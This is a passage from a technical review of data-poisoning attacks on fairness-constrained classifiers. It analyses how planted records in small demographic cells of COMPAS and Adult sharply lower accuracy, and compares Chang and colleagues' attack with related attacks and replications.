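The reductions method retrains the classifier with new weights, so it can fit the poison, and we can use the crude model to roughly estimate when it would. The 211 planted records outweigh the 686 identical-looking negatives once each planted record has a weight above 3.3. But raising the weights in one cell of positives lowers them in the other. As the multipliers rise, the larger cell's labels therefore flip to "negative" when weights in the poisoned cell reach about 2.8, before the classifier fits the poison. At ε = 0.20 the order is reversed, because the 422 planted records need a weight of only 1.6 and the larger cell would not flip until 2.2.

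This model leaves out the constraint on false positives, and real planted records don't look exactly like the negatives around them, so it can't predict how much of the poison a learner will fit, but it does get the direction right. Chang and colleagues report that the reductions learner with a tolerance of 0.01 classified about 20% of the poison correctly at ε = 0.10 and almost 40% at ε = 0.20, while its accuracy on the clean training data fell.

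### How far any cell's rate can move

Blum and colleagues prove a general limit. Let r be the cell's share of the clean data and α the malicious noise rate. For any fixed classifier, the adversary can change the true positive rate measured in the cell by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha}$$

The formula follows from counting the cell's records. After the attack, the cell's honest records make up (1 − α)r of the training set and its planted records make up at most α, so the fraction is the largest share of the cell that can be poison. If the classifier's rate on the honest records is T and it gets all the planted records wrong, the measured rate falls by T times this fraction. If it gets them all right, the rate rises by (1 − T) times the fraction. Neither T nor 1 − T can be larger than 1, so the measured rate can't move by more than the fraction in either direction.

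At ε = 0.10 (α = 9.1%), the limit is 58% for the small COMPAS cell and 24% for the larger group's positives. The drop of 0.55 in the running example is 0.95 × 58%. An attacker could raise the small cell's rate by only 0.05 × 58%, or about 0.03, because the rate is already 0.95 and cannot exceed 1.

The limit is α divided by the cell's share of the *poisoned* training set. The same division gives small cells their large cost adjustments. For the small COMPAS cell, the limit is 9.1% divided by 15.6%, or 58%. The table gives the limit for several cells.

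| Cell or group | Clean share r | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 9.1% (ε = 0.10) | α = 16.7% (ε = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high-earning women | 2.6% | 28% | 67% | 79% | 88% |
| COMPAS, smaller group, positive | 7.2% | 12% | 42% | 58% | 74% |
| The same cell in the raw COMPAS records | about 16% | 6% | 25% | 39% | 56% |
| COMPAS, larger group, positive | 31.8% | 3% | 14% | 24% | 39% |
| COMPAS, whole smaller group (demographic parity) | 39.7% | 2% | 12% | 20% | 34% |

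The last row uses a second result from Blum and colleagues, which has the same form but replaces r with the share of the whole group. Under demographic parity, the same 211 records can therefore move the smaller group's rate by at most 20 percentage points. The attacker has more leverage under equalized odds because the averages are over smaller sets of people.

Konstantinov and Lampert give a corresponding bound for finite samples, which covers the shifts in both groups together with high probability. For true positive rates, the bound is 2α/(r/3 + α), where r is the share of the smaller cell. Its constants are loose enough that it is about 1.6 for the small COMPAS cell at ε = 0.10, even though no fairness gap can exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only if the adversary controls less than 2.4% of the data.

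The limit on a rate explains only part of the attacker's advantage, because the damage also depends on how many people are in the other cell. If the attacker put the 211 misclassified records among the larger group's positives instead, the measured rate there would fall by 0.23. The learner could close the gap by lowering the small cell's rate by the same amount, which would take about 35 mistakes and lower accuracy by 1.6 points. Poisoning the small cell lowers accuracy by 17.5 points, because the measured rate moves further and the cell that has to match it contains more people.

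### A fairness penalty without this leverage

Adding a fairness term to training does not have to favour small cells. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, study influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output on one case would change if a given training point were missing. They split the influence of training point i on case j into a part that comes from the loss and a part that comes from the fairness constraint. For a relaxed version of equal opportunity, the fairness part is

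$$\lambda\,\frac{\eta}{n}\,s_i\,\Theta(x_i,x_j)$$

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, η is the size of a training step, and Θ measures how strongly training on one case moves the prediction for the other. The factor s is +1 for positives in the group that currently has the higher total score, −1 for positives in the other group, and 0 for negatives. The formula does not include the size of the cell, so s has the same magnitude for a record in a cell of 152 as for a record in a cell of 671.

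This is because the relaxed constraint compares the *total* score the model gives to each group's positives, divided by n for both groups, whereas ordinary equal opportunity compares averages. Equal totals do not mean equal treatment when the cells differ in size. If the 152 positives in the smaller COMPAS group had an average score of 1, the 671 in the larger group would need an average of about 0.23 to satisfy the constraint. In their test on Adult, Wang, Wang and Liu first resampled the data to balance labels and groups, which largely removes the difference between totals and averages. A poisoned point's extra influence in a small cell therefore comes from requiring equal *rates*, and a learner that stops dividing by cell size no longer equalises those rates.

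### Why the leverage wears off

Each planted record makes the small cell larger, which reduces the influence of every record in it, including the planted ones. The factor 1/p, where p is the cell's share of the training data, falls from 13.9 on the clean data to 6.4 at ε = 0.10. If the adjustment on the larger cell stays at +0.10, as in the clean example, the weight of a record in the small cell falls from 1.44 to about 1.18.

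| ε | Planted records | Share of the cell that is poison | 1/p | Measured true positive rate | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 13.9 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 42 | 22% | 11.1 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 106 | 41% | 8.6 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 211 | 58% | 6.4 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 422 | 74% | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Each planted record has less effect than the one before, but more poison still does more harm because its growing share of the cell widens the gap. The first record lowers the measured rate by 0.62 percentage points and the 211th by only 0.11. The attacker gets half of the largest possible effect by planting as many records as there are honest people in the cell, which is 152 here. Adding poison also lowers 1/p, but this does not protect the learner, because the multipliers keep rising until the measured gap is within the tolerance.

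An attacker restricted to genuine records may run out of useful ones. On Adult, the pool contains about 1,180 high-earning women, which Chang and colleagues equate to ε = 7.69%. Beyond that point, their sampling attack has to take records from other cells, which do no further harm to accuracy. The useful records probably run out sooner. Based on how Chang and colleagues divided the data, about 570 of those women should be ordinary cases that a classifier tends to get right, leaving about 610 hard cases, or ε of about 4%. Adding the ordinary cases would raise the cell's measured rate again, which would explain why the gap measured on the poisoned Adult training data rose only until ε was around 5% and then fell.

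An attacker who can flip labels can overcome the shortage of high-earning women by relabelling low-earning women as high earners. But this can make the cell of high-earning women larger than the cell of high-earning men. At ε = 0.20 the attacker adds more than 3,000 records to a training set that has only about 2,940 positives across both sexes. If most of the added records were labelled as high-earning women, men would become the smaller positive cell, and the learner would make the larger adjustments to their records instead.

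## How does an attacker choose the points, and how much damage did the main experiment find?

An attacker who wants to exploit a small cell to poison a fair learner must choose which records to plant. Chang and colleagues wrote two algorithms to choose them and tested both on two kinds of fair learner and an ordinary classifier. Their experiment was the first to show that a fairness constraint can make a classifier much easier to poison.

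### Simplifying the attacker's problem

The attacker picks a set of records $D_p$ to add to the clean data $D_c$, knowing that the learner will train on both. The aim is the highest expected loss on ordinary people:

$$\max_{D_p}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(\hat\theta;X,Y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{average loss on }D_c\cup D_p\ \text{ subject to }\ \Delta(\theta,D_c\cup D_p)\le\delta$$

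Here θ stands for a classifier's parameters, and $\hat\theta$ for those the learner ends up with. The problem has two levels, because the attacker's maximisation contains the learner's constrained minimisation. To score even one candidate set, the attacker would have to train a fair classifier. The COMPAS pool holds 2,639 records, and the number of ways to choose 211 of them has more than 300 digits. Two-level problems are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear, meaning that no known method solves all of them efficiently.

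Chang and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem. They replace the loss on future people, which the attacker cannot see, with the loss on the training data. They also replace the limit on the fairness gap with a penalty λΔ added to the loss. This resembles the Lagrangian in the reductions method, except that the attacker chooses a fixed λ.

The penalty is still awkward because it isn't a sum over records. The effect of one planted record on the gap depends on which others are already there, as the diminishing returns in a small cell show. To get around this, Chang and colleagues score each record as if the entire poison consisted of copies of it, and then average these imaginary gaps:

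$$\max_{D_p}\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\Delta\big(\theta,\,D_c\cup\{(x,y)\}^{\varepsilon n}\big)$$

The exponent εn means that many copies of the record.

If all the poison goes into one cell and the classifier gets all of it wrong, the average of the imaginary gaps equals the actual gap, because the gap depends only on how many predictions in each cell are correct. The average is less accurate when the poison is spread across cells. In the earlier example, the classifier gets 95% of honest people right and every planted record wrong. If the 211 planted records are split evenly between the two groups' positives, the average is 0.39 but the actual gap is 0.26, because the poison lowers both groups' rates at once. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* criticises the copying step as a heuristic and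 instead measures each candidate together with the poison chosen so far.

### Choosing one record at a time

Each planted record now makes its own separate contribution to the objective, so the attacker can choose records greedily. The algorithm keeps a current classifier and, at each step, gives every record in the pool the score

$$\varepsilon\,\ell(\theta;x,y)+\lambda\,\Delta\big(\theta,\,D_c\cup\{(x,y)\}^{\varepsilon n}\big)$$

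At each of εn steps, the attack adds the record with the highest score to the poison, then adjusts the classifier slightly, as if training on the clean data plus that record. The first term of the score is larger for records that the classifier gets badly wrong, and the second is larger for records whose copies would make the classifier look unfair.

λ sets how much the gap term counts relative to the loss. At any step the exact gap term has only eight possible values, because it depends on which of the four cells the record is in and whether the classifier gets it right. In the running example, the gap is 0.55 for a misclassified record in the smallest COMPAS cell and between 0.22 and 0.25 for one in any other cell. The main results use λ = 100ε, which makes the score proportional to ℓ + 100Δ. A misclassified record in the smallest cell therefore gets about 30 points more from the gap term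 than one in any other cell. Loss can hardly make up that difference, since it is only 4.6 even when the model gives the true label a probability of 1%. So the algorithm should take misclassified records from the smallest cell for as long as the pool has any, starting with the highest-loss ones. With λ = ε, the difference shrinks to about 0.3, and loss decides most choices.

The two algorithms differ in the classifier they update. Algorithm 1 updates a fair classifier, adjusting it to reduce both the loss and the gap. Gradients need a smooth function, but the true gap jumps whenever a prediction changes, so Algorithm 1 uses a smoother stand-in that compares average scores in the cells instead of rates. Its classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), a model that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The stand-in can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so Chang and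 colleagues kept λ small, at ε on COMPAS and 0.1ε on Adult.

Algorithm 2 tracks an ordinary logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. The model's adjustments do not account for fairness. The algorithm never needs the gradient of the gap, so it can compute the gap exactly and give it a large weight.

Algorithm 1 is guaranteed to find poison that comes within $3Gd/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$ of the best possible value of the simplified problem, where G bounds the steepness of the objective and d bounds the size of the parameter space. The proof assumes the attacker can plant the same record repeatedly, but the experiments allowed each record only once. Algorithm 2 has no such guarantee, though with sampled records it usually did more damage to the fair learners.

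With λ = 0, Algorithm 2 ignores fairness and becomes an existing attack on ordinary classifiers, from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). That paper also used the procedure for defence, because along with the poison it produces an upper bound on the loss an attacker could cause. Chang and colleagues used the λ = 0 attack against the unconstrained model and, for comparison, against the fair ones.

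### How the experiment worked

An ordinary logistic regression predicts new arrests correctly for only 66.6% of the full COMPAS records, while always guessing the more common label is correct for 53%. This small gap makes the effect of an attack hard to see. Chang and colleagues therefore trained a preliminary SVM on each dataset and kept only the records with the smallest loss, 60% of them on COMPAS and 90% on Adult. They put all the remaining, harder records in the attacker's pool.

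They randomly split the remaining COMPAS records 4:1:1 into a training set, a test set and a pool. For Adult, they put half of the remaining records in the pool because high-earning women are scarce, then split the rest 70:30 into training and test sets. After the cleaning, logistic regression reached about 94% accuracy on both test sets.

The experiment compared four classifiers based on logistic regression: one with no fairness constraint, two trained using the reductions method with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.01 on equalized odds, and one produced using the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues with δ = 0. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random splits, 100 times on COMPAS and 50 times on Adult, and reported averages.

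They also tried three simple baselines: adding random records from the pool, random hard cases, and random records with their labels flipped. Hard cases make up 80% of the COMPAS pool, so the random records are mostly hard cases rather than typical people.

### How much accuracy the attacks cost on COMPAS

The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent when the attacker adds 211 genuine, correctly labelled records (ε = 0.10).

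| Records added | No constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| Random records from the pool | 94.3 | 92.1 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Random hard cases | 94.2 | 91.5 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| Fairness-blind attack (λ = 0) | 87.6 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| Algorithm 1 (λ = ε) | – | 81.2 | 77.6 | 73.9 |
| Algorithm 2 (λ = 100ε) | – | 80.6 | 73.1 | 71.6 |

The unconstrained model lost 6.1 percentage points of accuracy. Under Algorithm 2, the learner with a tolerance of 0.01 lost 20.4 points, and the exactly fair learner, which started from a lower accuracy, lost 15.8. When Chang and colleagues doubled the amount of poison to ε = 0.20, the accuracy of the fair models fell close to 61%, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts "no new arrest" for everybody.

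Letting the attacker flip labels lowered every model's accuracy further. The strongest labelling attacks reduced accuracy to 84.8% for the unconstrained model, 71.0% for the learner with δ = 0.01 and 68.3% for the exactly fair learner.

The fairness-blind attack is the most informative row in the table, because the same rule selected the poison for all four classifiers and only the training method differed. The classifiers lost 6.1, 12.5, 15.5 and 16.6 points, with larger losses under stricter constraints. This is good evidence that the constraint itself makes a classifier more vulnerable to poisoning, at least on these data. Comparing the unconstrained model with each fair model's worst result is less even-handed, since the fair models faced three attacks and the unconstrained model only one.

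In the column for δ = 0.01, the fair model lost 4.3 points when random records from the pool were added, though such records did not harm the unconstrained model. A fair learner can therefore suffer from badly collected data even if nobody is attacking it. The fair model lost another 11.2 points when the attacker chose records by loss, and 4.9 more when the attacker also took the fairness gap into account.

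### Why an attack that ignores fairness did almost as well

Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker who ignores the fairness gap is less effective. At ε = 0.10, this is clearly true only for the learner with δ = 0.01. Across the two attack settings and three fair learners on COMPAS, the attack that ignored the gap lowered accuracy more than Algorithm 2 did in three of the six comparisons.

The likely reason is that the highest-loss records were already in the smallest cell. Positive labels are much rarer in the smaller group, and the classifier has race as a feature. An ordinary model will therefore tend to give a low probability to the correct label for positives in that group, especially unusual ones. An attacker who simply sorts the pool by loss will find many of these records near the top. Chang and colleagues do report that most of the poison in the more effective attacks came from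 the smallest cell.

The fairness term mattered more when the attacker could add more records. Up to ε = 0.10, Algorithm 2 and the blind attack had similar effects on accuracy overall. Beyond that, the blind attack's gap in the training data stopped growing and accuracy began to level off, while under Algorithm 2 the gap kept growing and accuracy kept falling. This parallel between the gap and accuracy supports the explanation that the fair learner loses accuracy because it corrects for a false gap.

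Extra weight on under-represented points can't fully explain the damage, because post-processing doesn't reweight training points and still lost nearly as much accuracy as the stricter reductions learner. Both methods equalise rates measured within cells, so an attacker who distorts the rate in a small cell can harm either.

### Less fair on new people

The attacks also defeated the purpose of the fairness constraint. The next table gives the equalized-odds gap on clean test data, again at ε = 0.10 with genuine records.

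| Records added | No constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random records from the pool | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Fairness-blind attack | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Algorithm 1 | – | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm 2 | – | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Without poison, each fair learner had a smaller gap than the unconstrained model. Under Algorithm 2, each had a larger gap, and the stricter the tolerance on the training data, the larger the gap on the test data. Targeting the fairness gap made the most difference against the exactly fair learner, where Algorithm 2 and the blind attack left accuracy almost the same (71.6% and 70.8%) but Algorithm 2 produced about twice the unfairness.

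The individual estimates are noisy. A COMPAS test set has 528 records, and only about 38 of them are in the smallest cell, so one person changes the true positive rate there by 2.6 percentage points. Averaging over 100 random splits removes much of this noise, and noise alone could not produce gaps of 0.37 or 0.53.

The 0.53 figure also fits the mechanism, since it nearly equals the false gap of 0.54 that the poison created in the training data. Post-processing seems to have closed that gap entirely by lowering the larger group's rate. Its accuracy on the smaller group was indistinguishable from the unconstrained model's, while its accuracy on the larger group fell sharply. The reductions learner with δ = 0.01 fitted about a fifth of the planted records, so it needed to lower the larger group's rate by less, which agrees with its smaller gap of 0.37.

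In all the fair models, the larger group lost more accuracy than the smaller one, whereas in the unconstrained model the smaller group lost more.

### Which group lost the most?

The arrest rates confirm that Chang and colleagues swapped the names of the two COMPAS groups. The larger group, which lost most under the fair models, was therefore Black defendants. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) reports that 1,661 of the Black defendants (52%) and 822 of the white defendants (39%) in the full data had a new arrest within two years. Chang and colleagues report a rate of 52.3% for the group they call white. Responsibly's *Demo*, which reruns ProPublica's analysis with a Python fairness toolkit, gives the same rate for Black defendants.

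(Their rate for the other group, 41.9%, is also wrong. It doesn't fit their own total of 2,483 people with positive labels, whereas the 39.1% in the original records does.)

The reversal changes which defendants the results describe, but not the accuracy figures. Most of the planted records described white defendants who had a new arrest. The fair learners then became less accurate mainly for Black defendants, whose records the attacker had largely left alone.

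### What cleaning the data did

The attack's success on COMPAS depends partly on how Chang and colleagues prepared the data. They removed the hardest 40% of records, which affected some cells more than others. The following estimates combine the original counts with the average shares after cleaning.

| Cell | Original records | Kept after cleaning (about) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, negative | 1,514 | 900 | 60% |
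| Larger group, positive | 1,661 | 1,010 | 61% |
| Smaller group, negative | 1,281 | 1,030 | 80% |
| Smaller group, positive | 822 | 230 | 28% |

Cleaning removed nearly three-quarters of the smallest cell, and the people it removed then became the attacker's best ammunition.

Ordinary models do make many errors on this cell. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, a logistic regression trained on uncleaned COMPAS data missed 61% of white defendants who had a new arrest, compared with 31% of Black defendants. A rule that discards the examples a model misclassifies will discard many of the people for whom the model is already least accurate. In this case it also widened the gap between the groups' rates of positive labels from 13 percentage points to about 35, so a fair learner trained on the cleaned data has a harder task even before anyone poisons it.

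The attack partly reverses the cleaning. If all 211 planted records go into the smallest cell, its share rises from 7.2% to 15.6%, the same as in the original data. Hard cases then make up about 58% of the cell, compared with 72% originally. The poisoned cell's size and difficulty are therefore normal by the standards of the real records, but its combination with three other cells that contain only easy cases is unusual.

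Enforcing fairness reduced accuracy much less on the original data, where every cell includes hard cases. In the 2016 experiments, the method of Hardt and colleagues brought both error-rate differences to within 0.01 on uncleaned COMPAS records, while accuracy fell 2.3 points, from 66.8% to 64.5%. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the same method lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on the cleaned data and by 16.8 points after the fairness-blind attack.

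The test set is also clean, so it contains almost nobody like the people the attacker plants. Learning to recognise them doesn't improve the classifier's test score, and any mistakes this causes on easy cases lower it. In the original records, hard positives from the smaller group are about 11% of everybody, so a court using such a classifier would encounter them regularly.

Much of the damage came from the attacker's choice of records and not just from their difficulty, because adding random hard cases lowered the fair learners' accuracy by at most 5.3 points. But the 20-point fall was measured on an artificially easy version of COMPAS. Such a fall would be almost impossible to observe on the original data, where ordinary accuracy is only about 14 points above constant guessing.

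Cleaning the data may also have made the unconstrained model more resistant to poisoning. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove for idealised, bell-shaped data that a linear classifier can resist poisoning if its two classes are far apart and vary little, and if the attacker has a small range of points to choose from. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, and removing the hardest cases pulls the classes apart. The fair learners trained on the same well-separated data and still lost far more, so cleaning cannot explain the whole difference, but it is unclear how large the difference would be on ordinary data.

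### Weaker results on Adult

Adult was cleaned less aggressively, and the sampling attacks did much less damage there. The table gives the lowest average accuracy under any of the three algorithmic attacks at ε = 0.10.

| Attack | No constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 92.7 |
| Adversarial sampling | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| Adversarial labelling | 89.3 | 85.5 | 80.9 | 81.1 |

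On Adult, when the attacker used genuine records, the learner with δ = 0.01 lost about two points, the exactly fair learner lost 3.4, and the unconstrained learner lost 0.3. Fair models were still more vulnerable, but the effect was much smaller than on COMPAS. Random label flipping, which requires no algorithm, harmed every model on Adult more than the best sampling attack did.

The damage was limited partly because the attacker ran out of useful high-earning women. The sizes of the cells also limit it. A learner that closes a gap by misclassifying high-earning men can lose at most 16.5 points of accuracy, because they are 16.5% of the training data. The corresponding cell on COMPAS is almost twice as large.

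The damage was also severe when the attacker could flip labels. The two strictest learners fell to about 81% accuracy, the same as a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone. Chang and colleagues' description of the fair models as barely better than constant prediction applies only to these labelling attacks. After the sampling attacks, the fair models were still 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate than constant prediction.

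The fairness gaps on Adult are harder to interpret. Under Algorithm 2's labelling attack, both strict learners had a test gap of only 0.09, while less damaging labelling attacks produced gaps between 0.21 and 0.34. This is probably because a classifier that predicts a low income for almost everyone treats men and women equally, so an attack that greatly reduces accuracy can leave little measurable unfairness. Algorithm 2's sampling attack raised the gap from 0.04 to 0.07 for δ = 0.01 and from 0.03 to 0.19 for exact fairness.

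*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack on a fair classifier trained on Adult, which is less heavily cleaned than the COMPAS data. With 10% invented records, the classifier's accuracy fell from 81.1% to between 76.8% and 79.3%. The attacker could invent features as well as labels, yet accuracy fell by only about two to four points, which suggests that the falls on cleaned COMPAS are not typical.

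### A partial replication

*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* reran the attack on COMPAS with the same cleaning but with SVMs instead of logistic regression. Over five runs, adversarial sampling reduced the accuracy of a reductions learner with δ = 0.1 from 94.9% to 82.4%, and the accuracy of an exactly fair learner from 87.7% to 74.0%. These losses are close to the original ones. The loss also grew slightly as the tolerance became stricter, from 12.0 points at δ = 0.12 to 13.8 at δ = 0.05.

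The rerun found fairness gaps of 0.07 for δ = 0.1 and 0.16 for exact fairness, much smaller than the 0.29 and 0.53 that Chang and colleagues found with Algorithm 2. However, the description of the attack in the rerun matches Algorithm 1, which produced gaps of 0.12 and 0.25 in the original experiment and varied a good deal from run to run. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but the rerun provides no evidence for the largest gaps.

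It also did not include an unconstrained classifier, so it cannot show that fair learners lose more accuracy than ordinary ones. In late 2025, *Adversarial Bias* still left testing its attack on fairness-enhanced models to future work.

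## Do other poisoning attacks also work through small groups?

Chang and colleagues' attack does most of its harm through one small cell. Most other attacks on fairness make an ordinary classifier unfair. Such a classifier gives small cells no extra weight, so the success of these attacks is not evidence about the weighting.

Four papers describe attacks on training data. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* introduced a gradient attack, and *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* introduced the anchoring and influence attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* introduced three "online" attacks, and *Adversarial Bias* introduced the Proportional Fairness Attack. Two other papers, *EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) and *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025), describe attacks on federated learning,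 in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

In the table, the advantaged group is the one with the higher share of positive labels.

| Attack | Aim | Victim | What the attacker may change | Where the poison lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues (2020) | Lower accuracy | Fair and ordinary learners | Choice of records, or labels too | Mostly the smallest cell |
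| Gradient attack (2020) | More unfairness | Ordinary | Features and labels | Not reported |
| Anchoring and influence attacks (2021) | More unfairness; the influence attack can also target accuracy | Ordinary | Features and labels | Advantaged positives, disadvantaged negatives |
| Online attacks (2021) | Either, or a mixture | Fair | Choice of records, labels, or one feature | Not reported |
| Proportional Fairness Attack (2025) | More unfairness | Ordinary | Labels, sometimes features | Advantaged positives, disadvantaged negatives; split not reported |
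| EAB-FL (2024) | More unfairness | Ordinary and fair federated learners | Model updates | No cell |
| Kasyap and colleagues (2025) | More unfairness | Ordinary and fair federated learners | Model updates | No cell |

### Attacks on learners with a fairness constraint

Apart from Chang and colleagues' own, only the online attacks poison the data of a fair learner. They also add one record at a time, but they score each candidate together with the poison chosen so far:

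$$w\,\ell(\theta;x,y)+(1-w)\,\gamma\,\Delta\big(\theta,\,D_c\cup D_p\cup\{(x,y)\}\big)$$

The attacker sets w between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the score depends only on the loss, and at w = 0 only on the fairness gap. The factor γ puts the two on the same scale. After each choice, the attacker updates its own fair classifier on the clean data and all the poison. The first version of the attack selects genuine records, the second may also use records with flipped labels, and the third flips one binary feature of each candidate.

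The experiments used the cleaned COMPAS data and ε = 0.10, and compared two fairness rules, demographic parity and equalized odds. This comparison tests the weighting because an attacker should have less leverage under demographic parity, which averages over whole groups. The table gives test accuracy (%) before and after the sampling attack with w = 1. The first four rows are reductions learners and the last is the post-processing method.

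| Tolerance δ | Equalized odds | Loss | Demographic parity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 95.0 → 81.1 | 13.9 | 88.7 → 82.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.10 | 94.9 → 80.7 | 14.2 | 86.7 → 81.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.07 | 94.9 → 80.0 | 14.9 | 80.3 → 75.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 94.8 → 79.6 | 15.2 | 76.8 → 72.2 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 87.7 → 72.4 | 15.3 | 85.9 → 79.0 | 6.9 |

The losses under demographic parity are less than half as large. This fits Blum and colleagues' proof of a tighter limit on how far poisoned data can move a whole group's rate.

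The reductions rows are weaker evidence than they look. Demographic parity had already greatly reduced those learners' accuracy before the attack, so it had less room to fall. The learners may also have been far from the best solution, because on clean data the post-processed classifier was more accurate (85.9% against 76.8%) and fairer (a gap of 0.05 against 0.10) than the strictest of them. The last row avoids most of this problem because its two classifiers started within two points of each other in accuracy, and the one under equalized odds lost more than twice as much.

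The fairness gaps follow the same pattern. When the attacker cared only about unfairness (w = 0), the sampling attack raised the equalized-odds gap from about 0.08–0.11 to 0.13–0.19, with the largest gaps under the strictest tolerances. Under demographic parity, it raised the gap by at most 0.02, and stricter learners stayed fairer. Changing features worked better there, widening the reductions learners' gap by 0.05 to 0.08.

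More poison also brought diminishing returns. Against a reductions learner with δ = 0.07 under equalized odds, a sampling attack with w = 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6.7 points at ε = 0.025, 12.8 at 0.05, 14.0 at 0.10 and 15.0 at 0.15. A small cell filling up with poison would produce this curve, but other things might too, and *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* does not report which cells the records came from.

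At ε = 0.10, the online attacks took 9 to 17 seconds, compared with 19 to 92 minutes for three older attacks that ignore fairness but can invent both features and labels. The online attacks were not always the most harmful, though. Under equalized odds, one of the older attacks lowered the exactly fair learner's accuracy to 65.3%, while the most harmful online attack lowered it to 68.8%. An attacker who can invent records may not need to consider fairness to damage a fair learner.

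### Making an ordinary classifier unfair

The gradient attack aims at disparate impact, which occurs when the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions is much lower than the advantaged group's. The attacker takes a separate set of clean records and pretends that the right answer is "positive" for everyone in the disadvantaged group and "negative" for everyone in the advantaged group. It then looks for poison that makes the trained classifier as wrong as possible about these pretend answers:

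$$L=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{disadvantaged}}\ell(x_k,1)+\frac{p}{m}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{advantaged}}\ell(x_j,0)$$

Here p and m are the sizes of the two groups, and the factor p/m gives the groups equal weight in the attacker's objective. This weighting does not change how the victim trains.

Each planted record starts as a genuine one with its label flipped. The attacker then works out how a small change in the record's features would change the retrained classifier, and moves the features in the direction that raises L. For a linear classifier with training loss $\mathcal L$, that direction is

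$$\nabla_x L=-\big(\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\big)\big(\nabla_\theta^2\mathcal L\big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$$

From right to left, the factors describe how L depends on the classifier's parameters, how far the parameters move when pushed, and how the record's features push on them. If the classifier already gets the starting record right, the slope is almost zero, so the record hardly moves.

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* tested a poisoning attack on artificial datasets of 2,000 records and on 6,167 people in COMPAS. The attack widened the gaps between groups in demographic parity and error rates, with a moderate effect on accuracy. It had a larger effect when the groups already differed more. An attack designed only to lower accuracy affected fairness much less. Poisoned data designed against logistic regression also worked on SVMs and naive Bayes classifiers, but less well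 on decision trees and random forests. None of the attacked models had a fairness constraint.

The anchoring attack needs no gradients. The attacker picks a target with a negative label from the advantaged group and plants records close to that person, in the same group but with positive labels. In the disadvantaged group, the attacker plants negative records around a target with a positive label. The attacker may pick targets at random or choose people with the largest number of similar neighbours, so that each planted record affects more people.

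The influence attack starts with one advantaged positive and one disadvantaged negative, copies each many times, and adjusts their features by gradient. Its objective adds a fairness term to the usual loss:

$$\ell_{\text{fair}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i)$$

where z records the group, $\bar z$ is its average, and d is the signed distance from the classifier's boundary. The sum is large when one group lies mostly on the positive side and the other mostly on the negative side.

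*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* tested both attacks on German credit records, COMPAS and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. The influence attack did the most harm to fairness. Two teams later tried to reproduce the work. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce it from the paper alone, but their partial reimplementations supported three of its five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a study with the same title, confirmed most of the claims and published corrections.

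In these experiments, the victim minimised an ordinary loss, and the fairness term appeared only in the attacker's objective. Some later work misdescribes this setup. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) says that the attacks increased disparity "in classifiers trained with fairness constraints", and *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* describes them similarly.

The anchoring and influence attacks also poison the opposite kind of cell from Chang and colleagues' attack. If all 211 of the records that Chang and colleagues plant in COMPAS go to the smaller group's positives, that group's recorded positive rate rises from 18% to 35%, closer to the larger group's 53%. The anchoring and influence attacks add positives to the group where they are already more common and negatives to the group where positives are rarer. This strengthens the link between group and label, which an ordinary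 learner picks up.

### The Proportional Fairness Attack

The Proportional Fairness Attack of November 2025 uses the same two cells. It trains a stand-in for the victim model on the clean data plus the poison so far, then finds advantaged people the stand-in predicts as negative or disadvantaged people it predicts as positive. It copies some of these records, labels the advantaged copies positive and the disadvantaged copies negative, then retrains and repeats. Since it needs only predictions, it also works against decision trees.

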